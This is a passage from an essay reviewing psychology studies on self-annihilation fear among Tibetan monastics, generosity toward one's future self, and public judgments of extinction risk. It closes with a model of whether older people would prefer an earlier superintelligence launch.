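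Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, then completed a questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concern self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". In a third task, 240 monastics, 240 Indians and about 700 Americans imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or let a stranger with the same disease have it, and it might help the stranger less or much more than it would help them.

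| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | not tested |
| Bhutanese | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | not tested |
| Indian Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Americans | 79 | 5.5 | 3.1 (Christian), 3.3 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |

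The monastics feared self-annihilation far more than any other group. Most also said they would keep the medicine to live six months longer, even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. The researchers asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer the questions about self-annihilation, and their answers averaged 2.2.

The claim in the paper's abstract that monastics feared death more than any other group goes further than the data. On the full questionnaire, which also covers matters such as punishment after death and the effect on one's family, monastics scored no differently from most other groups. Their unusual fear was specifically of losing the self, even though they said the self did not exist.

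Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics have accepted the doctrine without losing the feeling it is meant to remove. A nun who remembers her childhood still feels that those things happened to her. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an instinctive attachment to it, which only prolonged meditation can loosen. None of the participants were long-term meditators. The doctrine might even make death worse. If the nun still feels like one person throughout this life but no longer believes that any self passes into the next, death ends the only self she feels she has. The monastics reported as much belief in an afterlife as other religious groups, but people can believe in rebirth without believing that they will be the person reborn.

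The study did not randomly assign people to monastic life, so something else about that life might explain the difference. The medicine was also hypothetical, and the monastics may have been more honest than the others or thought they could do more good with the extra months. The study is therefore weak evidence that denying the self makes people more selfish, but good evidence that someone can sincerely deny the self, as a reductionist might, and still be very afraid of death.

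### Giving at the expense of a future self

*Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) reports a result closer to what Parfit expected. The study asked 125 people in an online panel to divide a possible $6 bonus between themselves and the charity Save the Children. One in four would receive the money, either in a week or in a year. People who felt less connected to the person they would be in a year gave more, but only when the money was due in a year. The correlation was modest, at −0.26.

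A correlation can't show that a weaker sense of connection causes generosity, so the researchers next tried to change that sense in a study of 155 people. They asked some participants how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay stable over the coming year, and asked others about ten reasons, which is hard enough to make a person doubt that stability. Participants then read about research suggesting either that people's characteristics stay the same or that they change. Those led to expect change gave significantly more than the others from a bonus due in a year, but about the same from one due in a week.

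A third study, of 140 people recruited at Columbia University, used only the reading passage and found the same pattern. Participants also chose between money tomorrow and a larger sum in a year. Those who expected to change chose the later sum 18 times on average, compared with nearly 22 times for those who expected to stay the same. They cared less about their future selves, both when the alternative was giving the money to charity and when it was taking the money sooner.

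The last study asked people to divide an imaginary $155 between a friend or acquaintance now and themselves in the future. Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous* reports that people who felt closer to the other person than to their future self gave that person $10 to $20 more. Only 68 of the original 199 participants remained in the analysis. When the researchers averaged everyone's answers for each decision, closeness to the other person correlated with the size of the gift at 0.71. The correlation within individuals was much weaker, with a median of 0.10 or 0.34 depending on the order of the tasks.

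### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bartels and colleagues changed students' ordinary expectations about whether their tastes and values would change. A student who reads that hers will change can easily picture a slightly unfamiliar person spending her money next year. The monastics hold a philosophical doctrine about every moment of life, which may have little effect on how they imagine their own future.

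The sacrifices are also very different. A few dollars next year matter little to most people, and someone could give them away without feeling less attached to life. In the medicine task, the sacrifice was half of the time a dying person had left.

A third explanation is that a weaker connection to the future makes people care less about their future selves without making them generally unselfish. The students who expected to change became more impatient. They gave more to charity when the money would otherwise have gone to their future selves, but not when the donation was due in a week. This supports the earlier point that a reductionist may care less about her own future without caring more about everyone else's.

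The earlier example, in which a person's concern for her future self halves every 50 years, still rests on a guess. These experiments involved small sums of money and delays of at most 50 years, so they can't show how quickly concern fades over centuries, or whether it would fade at all when the alternative is death.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the war that kills everyone was much worse than the other, because it would also destroy humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

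Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Of 257 British participants who read the plain version, 213 ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% dying and everyone dying, and only 23% chose the second.

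With eight billion people alive, going from no catastrophe to 80% dying adds 6.4 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore consider the first change worse. So should a self-interested person, whose own chance of dying rises by 80 percentage points in the first change and 20 in the second. But someone who gives this answer may still give the future some weight, and think that losing it would be less bad than the extra 4.8 billion deaths in the first change.

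Other participants read a version in which the victims were zebras, or one in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third version reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial disaster and have a long future. The last described that future as extremely long and happy, without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many people in each group considered the step to extinction the greater one.

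| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The same team repeated the study with American and student samples. Most results held up, but the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to be statistically reliable. The reminder may also have suggested to participants which answer the researchers wanted.

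The jump to about three-quarters is harder to dismiss. Under a strict person-affecting view, the happiness of people born after the recovery should make no difference, yet it changed most people's answers. But that version's description of extinction added that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", so some participants may have wanted to save civilisation rather than create happy lives.

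Other evidence suggests that people do value such lives. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants considered it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. But when Schubert and colleagues had earlier asked 183 Americans whether another happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

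Among 28 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 86% considered the step to extinction greater even in the plain version. They came from the effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to reducing existential risk, where Parfit's argument is well known. It is unclear from their answers whether this judgment led them to the cause or they learned it afterwards.

### Important, but not the top priority

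Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how people compare preventing extinction with other aims. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, they surveyed people in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. In each sample, between 66% and 70% of people called extinction within the next century bad, compared with 78% in the 2019 American study. The newer question also included the option "neither good nor bad", which more than a fifth chose. These studies did not compare extinction with a disaster that some people survive.

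In one group of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight aims, reducing this risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People readily agree that something is the highest priority when they aren't asked to rank it against other aims.

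The first group also gave inconsistent answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, but the median chance they thought would justify making it the top priority was 30%. For 71% of them, the required chance was higher than their own estimate. So at least a third must have agreed that extinction should already be the top priority while giving figures that implied it shouldn't. The 143 Chinese participants gave higher medians, 15% for the actual chance and 40% for the required one, but neither differed reliably from the American figures.

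Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some of 1,000 Americans to consider a threat to a city of a million people before answering about the whole world. This lowered how likely extinction had to be for people to make it the top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but had no reliable effect on how they ranked it against other problems. In another experiment, a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value didn't raise the priority people gave to extinction, and it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12% to 5%.

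Ranking healthcare above preventing extinction can make sense for someone who cares only about people now alive, so it doesn't necessarily show that people fail to apply their own beliefs. A 5% chance of extinction over a century means about 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year on average, while about 62 million people already die each year. For a person with 40 years left, the same steady risk gives about a 2% chance of dying in the catastrophe. For someone with this view, the choice depends on how many deaths extra money could prevent in each case, which the surveys didn't measure in any detail.

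The participants came from online panels and answered questions about extinction from any cause, including asteroids and nuclear war, so their rankings never described opinion about AI in particular. The rankings may also no longer describe public opinion, because they were collected before the AI incidents of 2026.

### Do older people want an earlier launch?

In the life-expectancy models, narrow self-interest makes older people want superintelligence sooner. None of these experiments asked people to choose a launch date, but the study of monks includes some indirect evidence about age.

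Among the Indians and Americans, older people feared self-annihilation less. The difference was about 0.03 to 0.04 points on the seven-point scale for each year of age, or more than a point between people 40 years apart. Age did not reliably predict fear among Buddhists, or whether people kept the medicine. If older people are less troubled by death, they may be less eager to gamble on escaping it. But people can be calm about death and still value life, and the medicine task gave no evidence that older people cared less about another six months.

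Polls on whether to pause or ban superintelligence would be a poor test of the prediction, even broken down by age. If older people favoured a pause more than the young, they might still be acting on the reasons in the models, but with different beliefs or with other people in mind.

Concern for grandchildren could be enough to make an old man prefer a later launch. In the earlier example with a starting risk of 50%, a man of eighty had a 54% chance of living to see a successful launch if it came in four years, and a 33% chance if it came in 21 years. For the young woman, the chances were 66% and 88%. If she is his granddaughter and he counts her survival equally with his own, the two dates are almost equally good. If he has two granddaughters of her age, the expected number of survivors among the three is 1.86 with the earlier launch and 2.09 with the later one, so he should prefer to wait.

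Distrust of technology could have the same effect by raising his estimate of the danger. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, he would selfishly want to launch once the risk falls to 33%. If he thinks the present risk is 60%, he would want to wait about six years. A young woman who thinks it is 0.5% would want to launch at once, even though she has far more time to wait.

He might also doubt that AI would extend his life. Suppose he expects to live ten more years without it, and the only choice is to launch now or never. If he is sure that a successful launch would give him no extra time, he should accept no risk. But if he sees a 1% chance that success would give him 1,400 years, and otherwise expects his usual ten, he should accept a risk of up to about 58%. If that chance is one in a thousand, he should accept up to about 12%. A purely selfish old man would therefore need very strong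 doubts about life extension to reject a moderately risky launch, unless he also discounts distant years or doesn't want to live that long.

Today's older people also grew up in a different period from today's young, so a single poll can't separate the effect of age from that of generation. A better test would be to ask the same people which launch date would be best for them and which would be best for everyone alive. Researchers would also ask about their health, how dangerous they think a launch would be, and whether they expect to receive any treatments that follow. If the models are right about self-interest, older and sicker people should choose earlier dates for themselves than younger, healthier people who give the same answers about the danger and the treatments.
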